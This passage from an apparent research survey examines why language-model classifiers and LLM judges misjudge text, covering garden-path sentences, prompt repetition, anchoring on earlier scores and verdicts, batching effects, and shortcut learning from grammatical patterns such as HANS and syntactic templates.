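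The old value reached the answer by different routes in different models. Ding traced these routes by blocking attention from chosen positions to the original statement. In six models, blocking attention only from the answer left the old value's influence intact, but blocking it from all later positions removed most or all of that influence. In those models, the old value reaches the answer through the words that follow the statement, including the correction. In the other three, which include the two largest, at least part of the influence comes directly from the original statement. Ding concludes that appending a correction is a weaker remedy than deleting the text it corrects.

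Other studies also found that outdated information can keep influencing a model's answers. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to the same items and asked only for the latest values. Accuracy fell towards zero with more updates because the models returned outdated values, and telling them to ignore the earlier input helped little. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that old information disrupted recall of new information more than the reverse in all 39 models tested.

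Models can also make the opposite error and discard too much. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All ten chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the chosen candidate's priority. When that candidate also had the highest score, and so remained the right choice, accuracy fell to 46.7%. When another candidate had the highest score, accuracy was 93.1%.

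A short written explanation before the answer raised the lower figure to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 points on average across four tasks. The same failure could affect a hotel review classifier. If a guest writes that the room was dirty, takes it back and then complains about the noise, Park and colleagues' results suggest that a model might drop the noise complaint, which still stands, along with the retracted sentence.

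### From word predictions to verdicts

A rejected reading may still influence a classifier's verdict. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) describes a common setup in which the component that assigns the category uses a causal model's state at the last token. That token comes after the disambiguating word, so its state can reflect the correct reading. But the model computes that state by attending to all the earlier tokens, including those it processed under the wrong reading. A language model that writes its verdict as a word, such as "safe", also attends to those earlier tokens' states.

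So a rejected reading could affect the verdict. Ding did not test whether it does, because the study measured predictions about words and never had a model classify anything as safe or unsafe. Models often wrongly answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?", but the sentences with the largest residue were not the ones that drew the most wrong answers. The correlation was between −0.30 and 0.15 in the ten models that passed the control questions, although both measures were reliable. If the residue does not predict answers to a direct question about the sentence, it may not predict verdicts either. Training on labelled examples might also teach a classifier to rely on the later states.

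Even if the effect is real, it would matter only for some texts. Suppose a rejected reading added 0.72 nats to the log-odds that a hotel review is a complaint. A score of 40% would rise to 58% and cross a threshold of 50%, but a score of 5% would rise only to about 10%. The 0.72 figure comes from word prediction and may be quite wrong for a classifier.

### Models that can revise

A bidirectional model computes each token's state from the words on both sides of it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example. When such a model processes the complete deer sentence, the state of "the deer" can already reflect "ran".

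Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024), in *When Only Time Will Tell*, studied how these states change as a sentence grows. They reran BERT from scratch each time they added a word, a procedure called restart-incremental processing. In one example, they compared "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention" with an unambiguous version that has "that" after "noticed". While BERT processed "the grant", the state of "noticed" stayed further from its final form in the ambiguous version. One word after "gained", the difference had almost disappeared.

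The revision was larger than the routine update that any new word causes. The state of the first verb moved by a cosine distance of about 0.15, compared with typically 0.05 at that range in an unambiguous sentence. Figures for reduced relatives were similar. Parsers built on bidirectional models also changed their analysis once the disambiguating word arrived.

The comparison with causal models is harder to interpret. Madureira and colleagues compared BERT with GPT-2, but the two models differ in training as well as direction. The study's garden-path sentences also resolve within three or four words, and in GPT-2's final layer the ambiguous and unambiguous versions had nearly the same states. A bidirectional model has the information it needs to revise a wrong reading, but it may still misread the sentence.

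Rerunning a model after every word is expensive. In *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2023), the cost for $n$ tokens is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} i^2 = \frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6}$$

because processing $i$ tokens takes on the order of $i^2$ operations. For 100 tokens the sum is 338,350, about 34 times the 10,000 for a single pass. Most of that work achieves nothing. In tests on three labelling tasks, only 8% to 21% of the reruns changed any earlier label. A model that decides for itself when to rerun did so at 10% to 25% of the steps, and even then most reruns changed nothing. A classifier that waits for the complete text avoids this expense, since it needs only one pass.

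Bidirectional models also tend to be better classifiers for their size. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same data, varying only the direction of attention and the training task within each pair. A bidirectional model with 400 million parameters beat a causal model with 1 billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another, even after the causal model was given further bidirectional training.

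*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on models' grammatical knowledge, estimates that causal models score about 9 points lower on a standard grammar test after adjusting for the amount of training data. However, the studies it covers examined only causal models above 1 billion parameters. The practical choice may therefore be between a small model that can revise its reading and a far larger one that cannot. Neither comparison measured how often a rejected reading affects the verdict.

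### Giving a causal model the text twice

A causal model gets something like a second look if the input contains the whole text twice, because it processes the second "the deer" after "ran" in the first copy. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) proposed this repetition for reasoning questions. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) then tested the mechanism on sentences that open identically and end differently. The states of the shared opening are necessarily identical in the first copy, but they differed in the second, so they contained information from the endings.

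Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, describe the gain by counting blocks of attention. With $k$ copies there are $k(k+1)/2$ pairs in which one copy can attend to itself or to an earlier copy. Only when it attends to an earlier copy can every word see the whole text, so the share of fully two-sided blocks is

$$\frac{k(k-1)/2}{k(k+1)/2} = \frac{k-1}{k+1}$$

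This fraction is one third for two copies and one half for three. The researchers fine-tuned seven causal models to label words, including those naming the features that restaurant reviewers praise or criticise. The first repetition helped most. With repetition, the models also usually outperformed versions of themselves converted to two-sided attention.

Repetition also helps models not specially trained for it. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven commercial and open models from early 2025, instructed not to reason before answering. Repeating the prompt significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated words. Gains were larger when the answer options came before the question,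 as one would expect if repetition lets the model reinterpret early words in light of later ones.

When the models reasoned step by step, the benefit mostly disappeared, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues point out that such reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar decline in a Qwen model, where the benefit was 3.09 points when the prompt told the model to answer directly but 0.67 with the default prompt. The method therefore suits monitors that answer immediately better than those that reason first.

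Repeating a short message takes little extra memory or computation, but doubling a long text doubles the memory for its stored states and quadruples the computation for attention. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduced both by repeating only the words that the model found most surprising. In a small Qwen model, repeating 15% of the words raised average accuracy from 66.9% to 68.3%, against 68.5% for full repetition. On one broad test of knowledge, however, full repetition lowered the score from 62.5% to 60.3%. Selecting words by surprise may also work poorly for garden-path sentences, because it favours the disambiguating word over the earlier words that need a second reading.

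None of these experiments used garden-path sentences, and Ding's results make it hard to predict how repeating one would affect the model's reading. The first copy would stay in the context with its original states and influence the second as one sentence influences the next. The residue would again favour the object reading, while the adaptation would favour the correct one. Leviathan and colleagues suggest keeping only the second copy's states in memory. That would remove the original states of "the deer", but the model would already have used them to compute the new ones.

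## How earlier context shifts a model's judgement

When a language model judges a text, it also processes whatever comes earlier in the input, such as a previous message, a previous score or other items to be judged. Some of this material helps clarify what the text means. The rest should not affect the judgement, but several experiments in 2026 found that it often does.

### Relevant and irrelevant context

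The review "We did not choose the Grand because of its breakfast" may or may not be a complaint. If the same guest wrote "We booked the Grand for its pool" just before it, the guest stayed at the Grand but chose it for another reason, so the review is not a complaint. If the pool sentence instead ends a different guest's review that comes first in the same input, it is not evidence of the second guest's reasons. A classifier should use the pool sentence only when the same guest wrote both sentences.

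Context also affects how people label text. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes a 2020 study in which annotators rated 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with and without the page title and the previous comment. The context changed 5% of the labels, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. Yet *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) reports that most systems that detect hate speech or toxicity still classify each comment without the one it replies to.

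Adding context indiscriminately doesn't help much. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites studies in which generic context had a negligible or harmful effect, and another in which including earlier replies raised a standard accuracy score for detecting whom a comment targets by 6 points. A prompt can also mark which text is only background. The prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives the earlier comment first, followed by an instruction to rate only the reply. But experiments with earlier scores show that models do not always keep the background separate from the text they are rating.

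### Earlier scores

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to move towards a number seen beforehand. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The typical estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for a similar effect in language models that grade text. Eight models graded the same 20 texts with each version of the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 5 with 4 as the pass mark. The baseline prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. A second version added that the text was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and a supposed earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from below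 the pass mark.

The table compares the third version with the baseline. Cohen's d is the change in the mean score divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Judge | Change in mean score | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
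| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The changes in pass rate in the last two rows could be due to chance.

The size of the earlier score sometimes hardly mattered. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 in the baseline, 4.80 when told of a revision and 4.36 when shown an earlier score, with little difference between earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9. The attempt number may have contributed to the lower scores, since the same prompts introduced it. The models' behaviour may also have been reasonable, since they were not told that the score was random, and a human examiner might reasonably mark down work that a colleague had failed. Still, the second judgement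 was not independent of the first, which matters if a company counts the two as separate checks.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on one summary. Asking the model for step-by-step analysis increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points and used 17.7% more tokens. Telling it to disregard earlier scores used 6.2% more tokens, and the drop was still 0.46 points.

The warning did better on real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content, where people had supplied the correct labels. Adding a wrong label to the prompt as the earlier verdict lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on 219 messages from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was present, and with step-by-step analysis it fell from 68.0% to 62.6%. On another 222 messages, which an older classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it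 didn't see the old label but only 11.3% when it did. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt avoids these losses and saves tokens.

### Earlier judgements of other items

A model that works through many items in one conversation sees its own verdicts on the previous ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether this history affects later verdicts. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items: whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item came either first in a new conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 judgements of other items. The answers in these histories were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly divided. Each model judged each item ten times per condition.

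The history changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of 8,387 comparisons. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals.

Models answered "yes" more often after all three types of history, although the paper's abstract says they moved towards the answer that prevailed in the history. Temkit measures the effect of a mostly-"no" history as the change in the share of "no" answers, which was −0.113. This means "yes" answers rose by about 11 percentage points after mostly-"no" histories, compared with about 10 points after balanced ones and 5 points after mostly-"yes" ones. The paper's examples show the same shift. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, rejected a comment about "the dumbest idea" ten times out of ten in a new conversation, but approved it ten times out of ten after a mostly negative history.

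The overall effect size, d = −0.17, understates how far answers moved because it averages positive and negative values that both represent more "yes" answers. It is still useful for comparing items. The effect was −0.36 where a model's ten fresh answers were most divided, compared with −0.15 where all ten agreed. However, a model may show no uncertainty about an item that a person finds ambiguous. In 79% of cases involving an item Temkit considered ambiguous, the model had given the same fresh answer every time.

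Fifty earlier judgements had about the same effect as five. Temkit also reports that five mostly-"no" judgements had the same effect whether they came at the start, came at the end or were spread through a conversation of fifty. But the other 45 judgements were evenly divided, and a balanced history of that length alone shifted the same two models about as far, so the five may have added nothing. That shift also weakens Temkit's advice to balance the history when new conversations are too expensive, since balance does not restore the verdict the model would give in a new conversation.

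Contrast between neighbouring items may explain part of the pattern. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this 6.4-point gap arise because each proposal appeared only once per round, so the other 29 were slightly better on average after a weak one. However, the contrast persisted in all three models when Li and Ding controlled for the quality of each proposal.

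### Many items in one prompt

Companies also save money by putting many items in one prompt, so that the instructions appear only once. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how this affects individual verdicts, using groups of 25 items. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged whether online comments were harmful, whether students' answers were correct and how many stars a review deserved. Each task had 2,000 items.

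Regrouping the same items at random changed 11% to 22% of the verdicts on comments and student answers. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. Regrouping barely changed overall accuracy, because new errors replaced old ones. In four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, regrouping changed 6% to 15% of verdicts.

A context can have a small effect on scores and still change many verdicts. Suppose half of all items score above the threshold, and a new context accounts for a share $D$ of the variation in scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of verdicts that change is

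$$F = \frac{\arccos(1 - D)}{\pi}$$

With $D$ at 1%, 4.5% of verdicts change, and with $D$ at 10%, 14.4% do.

Regrouping affected the reviews much less, changing only 2.9% to 3.9% of the verdicts on whether a review deserved at least four stars, because most reviews were clearly favourable or unfavourable. A hotel chain that grouped its reviews would thus see few changes overall, but the other two tasks suggest that neighbouring items affect the verdict on unclear ones, such as the sentence about the Grand's breakfast.

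### What is known about the cause

A causal model's architecture does not keep the items in a prompt separate. Both the texts of earlier items and the model's own verdicts on them affect its verdict on the next item. Xie and Alanwar found that replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another group changed 7% to 23% of verdicts on the next item, while replacing only the earlier texts changed 9% to 26%.

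A model's earlier judgements seem to affect its later ones more than other earlier text does. When Temkit replaced the balanced history with fifty factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, the shift fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in GPT-4.1 Nano, which is small enough to be due to chance, and from 0.45 to 0.18 in the small open model Llama 3.2 3B.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured anchoring in the probabilities that models assign to possible answers. Six small open models received versions of the United Nations question, preceded by an arbitrary low or high number. The study calculated the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, then averaged the answers, weighted by those probabilities. This average was usually higher after the high number than after the low one, typically by about 7 percentage points. The number shifted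 probability across the range of answers, so the effect was not due to chance in which answer a model produced.

To find out how much the number itself contributed, Valencia-Clavijo divided the prompt into four parts and removed them in every combination. The contribution of the number to one possible answer is its Banzhaf value,

$$\beta = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{S} \big[ v(S \cup \{\text{number}\}) - v(S) \big]$$

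where $S$ runs over the eight combinations of the other three parts and $v$ is the logarithm of the answer's probability. If removing the number lowers an answer's probability in most combinations, $\beta$ is positive.

The two measures did not always agree. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high number usually raised the estimate, yet its average contribution was smaller than the low number's. Some disagreement is expected because the average weights all 101 answers equally, so it can stay the same while probability moves from low answers to high ones. Banzhaf values show which part of the input affects the output, but the study does not identify a mechanism inside the model. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a 2025 study that traced anchoring in numerical estimates to a model's early layers, but nobody has shown that earlier verdicts on other items work through the same mechanism.

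Newer models may still have the problem. In Temkit's experiment, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed smaller effects than their makers' small models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a larger effect than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wu and Griffiths found in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that the order of evidence affected newer models more than their predecessors.

### Judging each item in a fresh context

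Xie and Alanwar recommend judging each item in a new conversation, so that other items and earlier verdicts can't influence the result. Temkit recommends the same, mainly where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. Voting is less effective. When Xie and Alanwar had a model judge each group in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, more than half of the changes in verdict between groupings remained, at nine times the cost.

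Giving each item a fresh context costs less than it might seem, because providers charge less for instructions that they have already processed and stored. Suppose the instructions have $S$ tokens, each item has $L$, and stored tokens cost a fraction $c$ of the normal price. An item in its own prompt then costs the equivalent of $cS + L$ tokens, and an item in a group of $k$ costs $S/k + L$ if the provider charges full price for the group's instructions. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, 100 per item, $c = 0.1$ and groups of 25, an item costs the equivalent of 200 tokens in its own prompt and 140 in a group. Without storage, an item in its own prompt would cost 1,100. Some providers only store instructions above a minimum length, so the saving is not always available.

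Judging an item alone does not guarantee accuracy, however. Where a model's verdict on an item alone differed from its majority verdict across fifteen random groupings, the majority verdict matched human labels more than half the time in four of ten combinations of model and task. Xie and Alanwar conclude that judging an item alone is "no privileged context". *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites three studies in which models judged more reliably when they saw several items together. But *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that applying several criteria in one call, a different kind of grouping, reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings.

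Some tasks also require comparing an item with the others. Li and Ding point out that a panel judges a grant proposal against the rest of the field. Similarly, a model can tell whether a review is a complaint from that review alone, but it has to compare complaints to pick the ten most serious.

Removing earlier context does the most harm when the meaning of a text depends on it. If a classifier receives "We did not choose the Grand because of its breakfast" without the same guest's sentence about the pool, no neighbouring review can bias it, but it must guess what the guest meant. A fresh context should therefore contain the whole review, and perhaps the booking record, but no other guests' reviews or earlier verdicts. For a reply in a discussion, it should include the comment being answered.

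Long conversations are harder to judge because earlier messages may be both evidence and a source of bias. *Amulet*, a method for judging conversations between people and AI assistants, found that people's intent changed between consecutive messages 60% to 70% of the time. A monitor therefore can't assume that an old request still applies, but if it discards the request, it may misread the reply. It can leave out its own earlier verdicts and reread the conversation each time, which removes one source of bias but requires processing more text.

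## When sentence form outweighs meaning

A classifier can misjudge an unambiguous sentence even when no misleading context surrounds it. This happens when the sentence shares a grammatical pattern with training examples that had a different label.

### How a pattern becomes a shortcut

Suppose a hotel chain trains a classifier on old reviews, a fifth of which are complaints. The words "We did not" open 19% of the complaints but only 4% of all reviews. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a review with this opening is a complaint is

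$$P(\text{complaint} \mid \text{opening}) = P(\text{complaint}) \cdot \frac{P(\text{opening} \mid \text{complaint})}{P(\text{opening})} = 0.2 \times \frac{0.19}{0.04} = 0.95$$

A classifier that labels every such review a complaint, ignoring the rest of the text, will be right 95% of the time but wrong about "We did not want to leave." This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that works for most training examples but does not determine the right label. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) applies the same idea to grammar and subject matter. It calls a grammatical pattern spuriously predictive when the pattern is much more frequent in one subject area than in the data as a whole, which makes the fraction in the formula large.

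Training may not correct a shortcut if the shortcut and the intended rule fit the examples equally well. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this with arithmetic in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 200 examples that each contained two numbers and an answer. The answer was always 2 more than the first number and 2 less than the second, so adding 2 to the first and subtracting 2 from the second both fit every example. For a new pair such as 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. On new pairs where the rules gave different answers, Llama followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

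### Same meaning, different grammar

Researchers can look for such shortcuts by rewording a text without changing its meaning and seeing whether the verdict changes. A changed verdict is an error called a label flip, which also occurs in guard models, the classifiers that screen messages to and from AI systems.

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network to rewrite a sentence in a requested grammatical structure. They used over 50 million English sentences, each paired with its Czech version machine-translated back into English. A parser labelled the sentences' structures so that the network could learn to express the same content in different forms. For example, the network rewrote one film review as two clauses joined by "and".

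The researchers rewrote test sentences in ten structures and tested two classifiers on them, both recurrent networks of a type common at the time. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other judged how two sentences were related. A test example counted as broken if the classifier got the original right and at least one rewording wrong. The rewordings broke 41.8% of the film sentences and 33.8% of the sentence pairs. Translating sentences into Czech and back, which mostly swaps words and leaves the grammar alone, broke about 20% in each task.

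These figures count an example as broken if any one of its several rewordings changes a correct verdict, so they are not falls in accuracy. If each of ten rewordings had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, about 40% of examples would break. Some rewordings also changed the meaning. When people labelled a sample of the rewordings that had fooled the classifiers, they chose the original label only about 77% of the time. The film review, for example, originally praised characters as "very creatively constructed", but the reworded version said only that they were "built".

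*Adversarial GLUE*, or AdvGLUE (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), dealt with this problem by checking the altered texts more strictly. It used 14 methods to alter tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Five people judged each automatically generated example that passed a first filter. The example stayed in the collection only if at least four of them agreed on a label and that label matched the original. Filtering removed around 90% of the generated examples.

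AdvGLUE changes grammatical structure in 672 of its 4,978 test examples. Six language models scored between 43% and 64% on these examples, compared with averages of 86% to 93% on the ordinary GLUE tasks. The gap overstates how much grammar matters, because the researchers kept only those generated examples that had already caused errors in three other models.

Iyyer and colleagues' network turned 65.4% of correct sentiment classifications into wrong ones when Wang and colleagues counted every rewording, but 6.9% when they counted only those that passed the filter. These figures give a rough range. The first includes rewordings that changed the meaning, and the second is probably too low because the filter also removed valid rewordings that caused errors in one model but not the others.

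### Word overlap in HANS

A different test keeps the words but changes how they relate. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, this shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261. About half of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction.

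McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence patterns. The shortcut gives the correct answer for half of the pairs. The table shows three versions of the shortcut, from the most general to the most specific, and how often BERT answered correctly after training on MNLI.

| Version of the shortcut | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | BERT, shortcut works | BERT, shortcut fails |
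|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the words appear | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| The words appear in an unbroken row | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| The words form a complete phrase or clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT's 84% score on the ordinary MNLI test gave little sign of the problem. When the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT was wrong every time. Earlier work had found that BERT handles grammatical tasks that require telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues therefore blame BERT's grammatical ability less than the MNLI training data, which did little to make BERT use that ability.

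People found HANS difficult too. Online workers answered 76% of the questions correctly and three linguists 97%. The workers did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), so unlike the models, they were probably not relying on word overlap.

Newer models that answer from a prompt do better. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI without any training examples. A BERT model they trained on MNLI scored 52% on HANS, close to guessing, because it classified the second sentence as following from the first in 94.7% of cases. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current leading models may score higher.

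A better score on HANS does not always mean better understanding. Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning, which raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model answer "no" more often. That helps on HANS, where models typically err by answering "yes".

A newer model fine-tuned for the task can still rely on word overlap. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both models scored about 92% on MNLI and over 99% on the HANS pairs where overlap gives the right answer. On the pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer, Llama scored 39.2% and Qwen 45.1%. The study reports no scores from before fine-tuning, so it does not show whether fine-tuning created the shortcut or failed to remove it. In either case, a company that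 fine-tunes a small model as a classifier risks the same weakness.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests newer models by deleting words. When the nouns were deleted from MNLI, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. RoBERTa, an older model fine-tuned for the task, kept 72%. The newer models depended more on the nouns, but they could still answer many questions without them. Some of that success may be legitimate, because the remaining verbs and adjectives carry meaning.

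### Grammatical templates and factual questions

While HANS concerns the relation between two sentences, Shaib and colleagues examined whether the grammar of a single prompt can determine a model's answer. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" share the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In their opening example, a model answered "France" to both.

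To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples drawn from Wikipedia facts. Each fact links two names, such as Paris and France, by a relation such as country, genre or occupation. Each relation had its own template. They kept the wording neutral so that only the grammar and the names could indicate the relation.

The researchers then asked the models to supply the second name, using five variants of the prompt. They tested each variant once with the relation's own template and once with a template from another subject area. The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The example wordings come from the template for countries.

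| Variant | Change to the training prompt | Example wording | Own template | Other area's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Similar words, same parts of speech | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Opposite words, same parts of speech | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
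| Disfluent | Random words, same parts of speech | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Same meaning, different grammar | "a fundamental association exists between" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 is striking because the model had seen both the wording and the type of fact in training, but never together. A larger model did not solve the problem. On the same comparison, the 1-billion-parameter version fell from 0.93 to 0.42 and the 7-billion-parameter version from 0.92 to 0.51. Models without instruction training showed similar drops.

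The experiment shows that the models used the template to decide what kind of answer to give. It is weaker evidence that they ignored meaning, because the neutral wording often allowed several answers. For example, the model completed the prompt "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" with "province". Only "Spain" was scored as correct, although nothing in the prompt indicates which answer is wanted.

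Shaib and colleagues also conclude from the antonym results that syntax can override meaning. Their example for countries tests this poorly because to "lack a superficial detachment" is nearly a double negative and could still describe a connection. The results for disfluent prompts are evidence against the conclusion. These prompts kept the template but made no sense, and accuracy fell to 0.13, so answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical of these models.

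The researchers then looked for the same dependence in models they had not trained, using tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions with fixed templates. On one task, judging the sentiment of tweets, they replaced words with synonyms and compared accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar templates. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 on familiar templates to 0.36 on unfamiliar ones, and OLMo-2-7B's fell from 0.85 to 0.48. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

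These gaps are hard to interpret. The researchers could not observe which templates a model had learned for each item, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its exact wording and unfamiliar if not. Templates that were harder for the model would therefore be counted as unfamiliar, which would produce a gap even without a shortcut. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm training on FlanV2 only for OLMo-2 and that they tested no reasoning models. A separate case study suggests that relying on grammatical form can also affect whether a model declines requests it should decline.

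### Training on varied sentences

If a shortcut comes from the training data, examples with more varied grammar should weaken it. Iyyer and colleagues added rewordings from their network to the training sets of both classifiers. Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, did the same with a new rewriting network, adding four rewordings of each training example. The table shows percentages before and after the additions.

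| Study | Task | Ordinary accuracy | Broken examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyyer and colleagues | Sentiment of film reviews | 83.1 → 83.0 | 41.8 → 31.4 |
| Iyyer and colleagues | Relation between two sentences | 82.1 → 82.7 | 33.8 → 19.8 |
| Huang and Chang | Sentiment of film reviews | 91.9 → 88.9 | 46.7 → 39.6 |
| Huang and Chang | Whether two sentences mean the same | 84.1 → 80.1 | 52.8 → 35.5 |
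| Huang and Chang | Whether one sentence follows from another | 63.2 → 60.7 | 58.3 → 33.9 |

Iyyer and colleagues tested their classifiers on the same grammatical structures they had added to the training data, so their results don't show how well the benefit carries over to other structures. Huang and Chang used a harder test: they trained on rewordings from their own network and tested on rewordings from Iyyer and colleagues' network. The training still reduced the number of broken examples, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 to 4 points. Faulty rewordings may account for some of that loss, since people in a separate check judged that 23.7% of the outputs from Huang and Chang's network were not paraphrases.

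McCoy and colleagues got a stronger result by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI. BERT then answered almost every HANS question correctly, with no loss of accuracy on MNLI. To test whether it had only memorised the 30 patterns, they repeated the training with some patterns left out. BERT sometimes improved on the omitted patterns too. For example, its accuracy rose from 1% to 93% on sentences such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", which does not mean that the senator saw the actor.

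With passive sentences, however, the additions created a new shortcut. "The authors were supported by the tourists" means that the tourists supported the authors. The researchers left out true examples like this one but kept passives whose second sentence was false. BERT's accuracy on the true ones fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned to answer no to any passive. Varied examples are therefore not enough unless each pattern appears with both labels. The hotel chain in the earlier example would need to add more praise that opens with "We did not" and keep the complaints that open the same way.

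Another approach states the intended rule in words during training. Gao and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda(\mathcal{L}_+ - \gamma \mathcal{L}_-)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the model's usual error on the training examples, $\mathcal{L}_+$ is its error when good advice precedes each example, and $\mathcal{L}_-$ is its error when misleading advice does. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much the advice counts. The minus sign penalises the model for reaching the right label by way of the misleading rule. On the HANS pairs where overlap fails, this raised Llama from 39.2% to 47.5% and Qwen from 45.1% to 50.3%.

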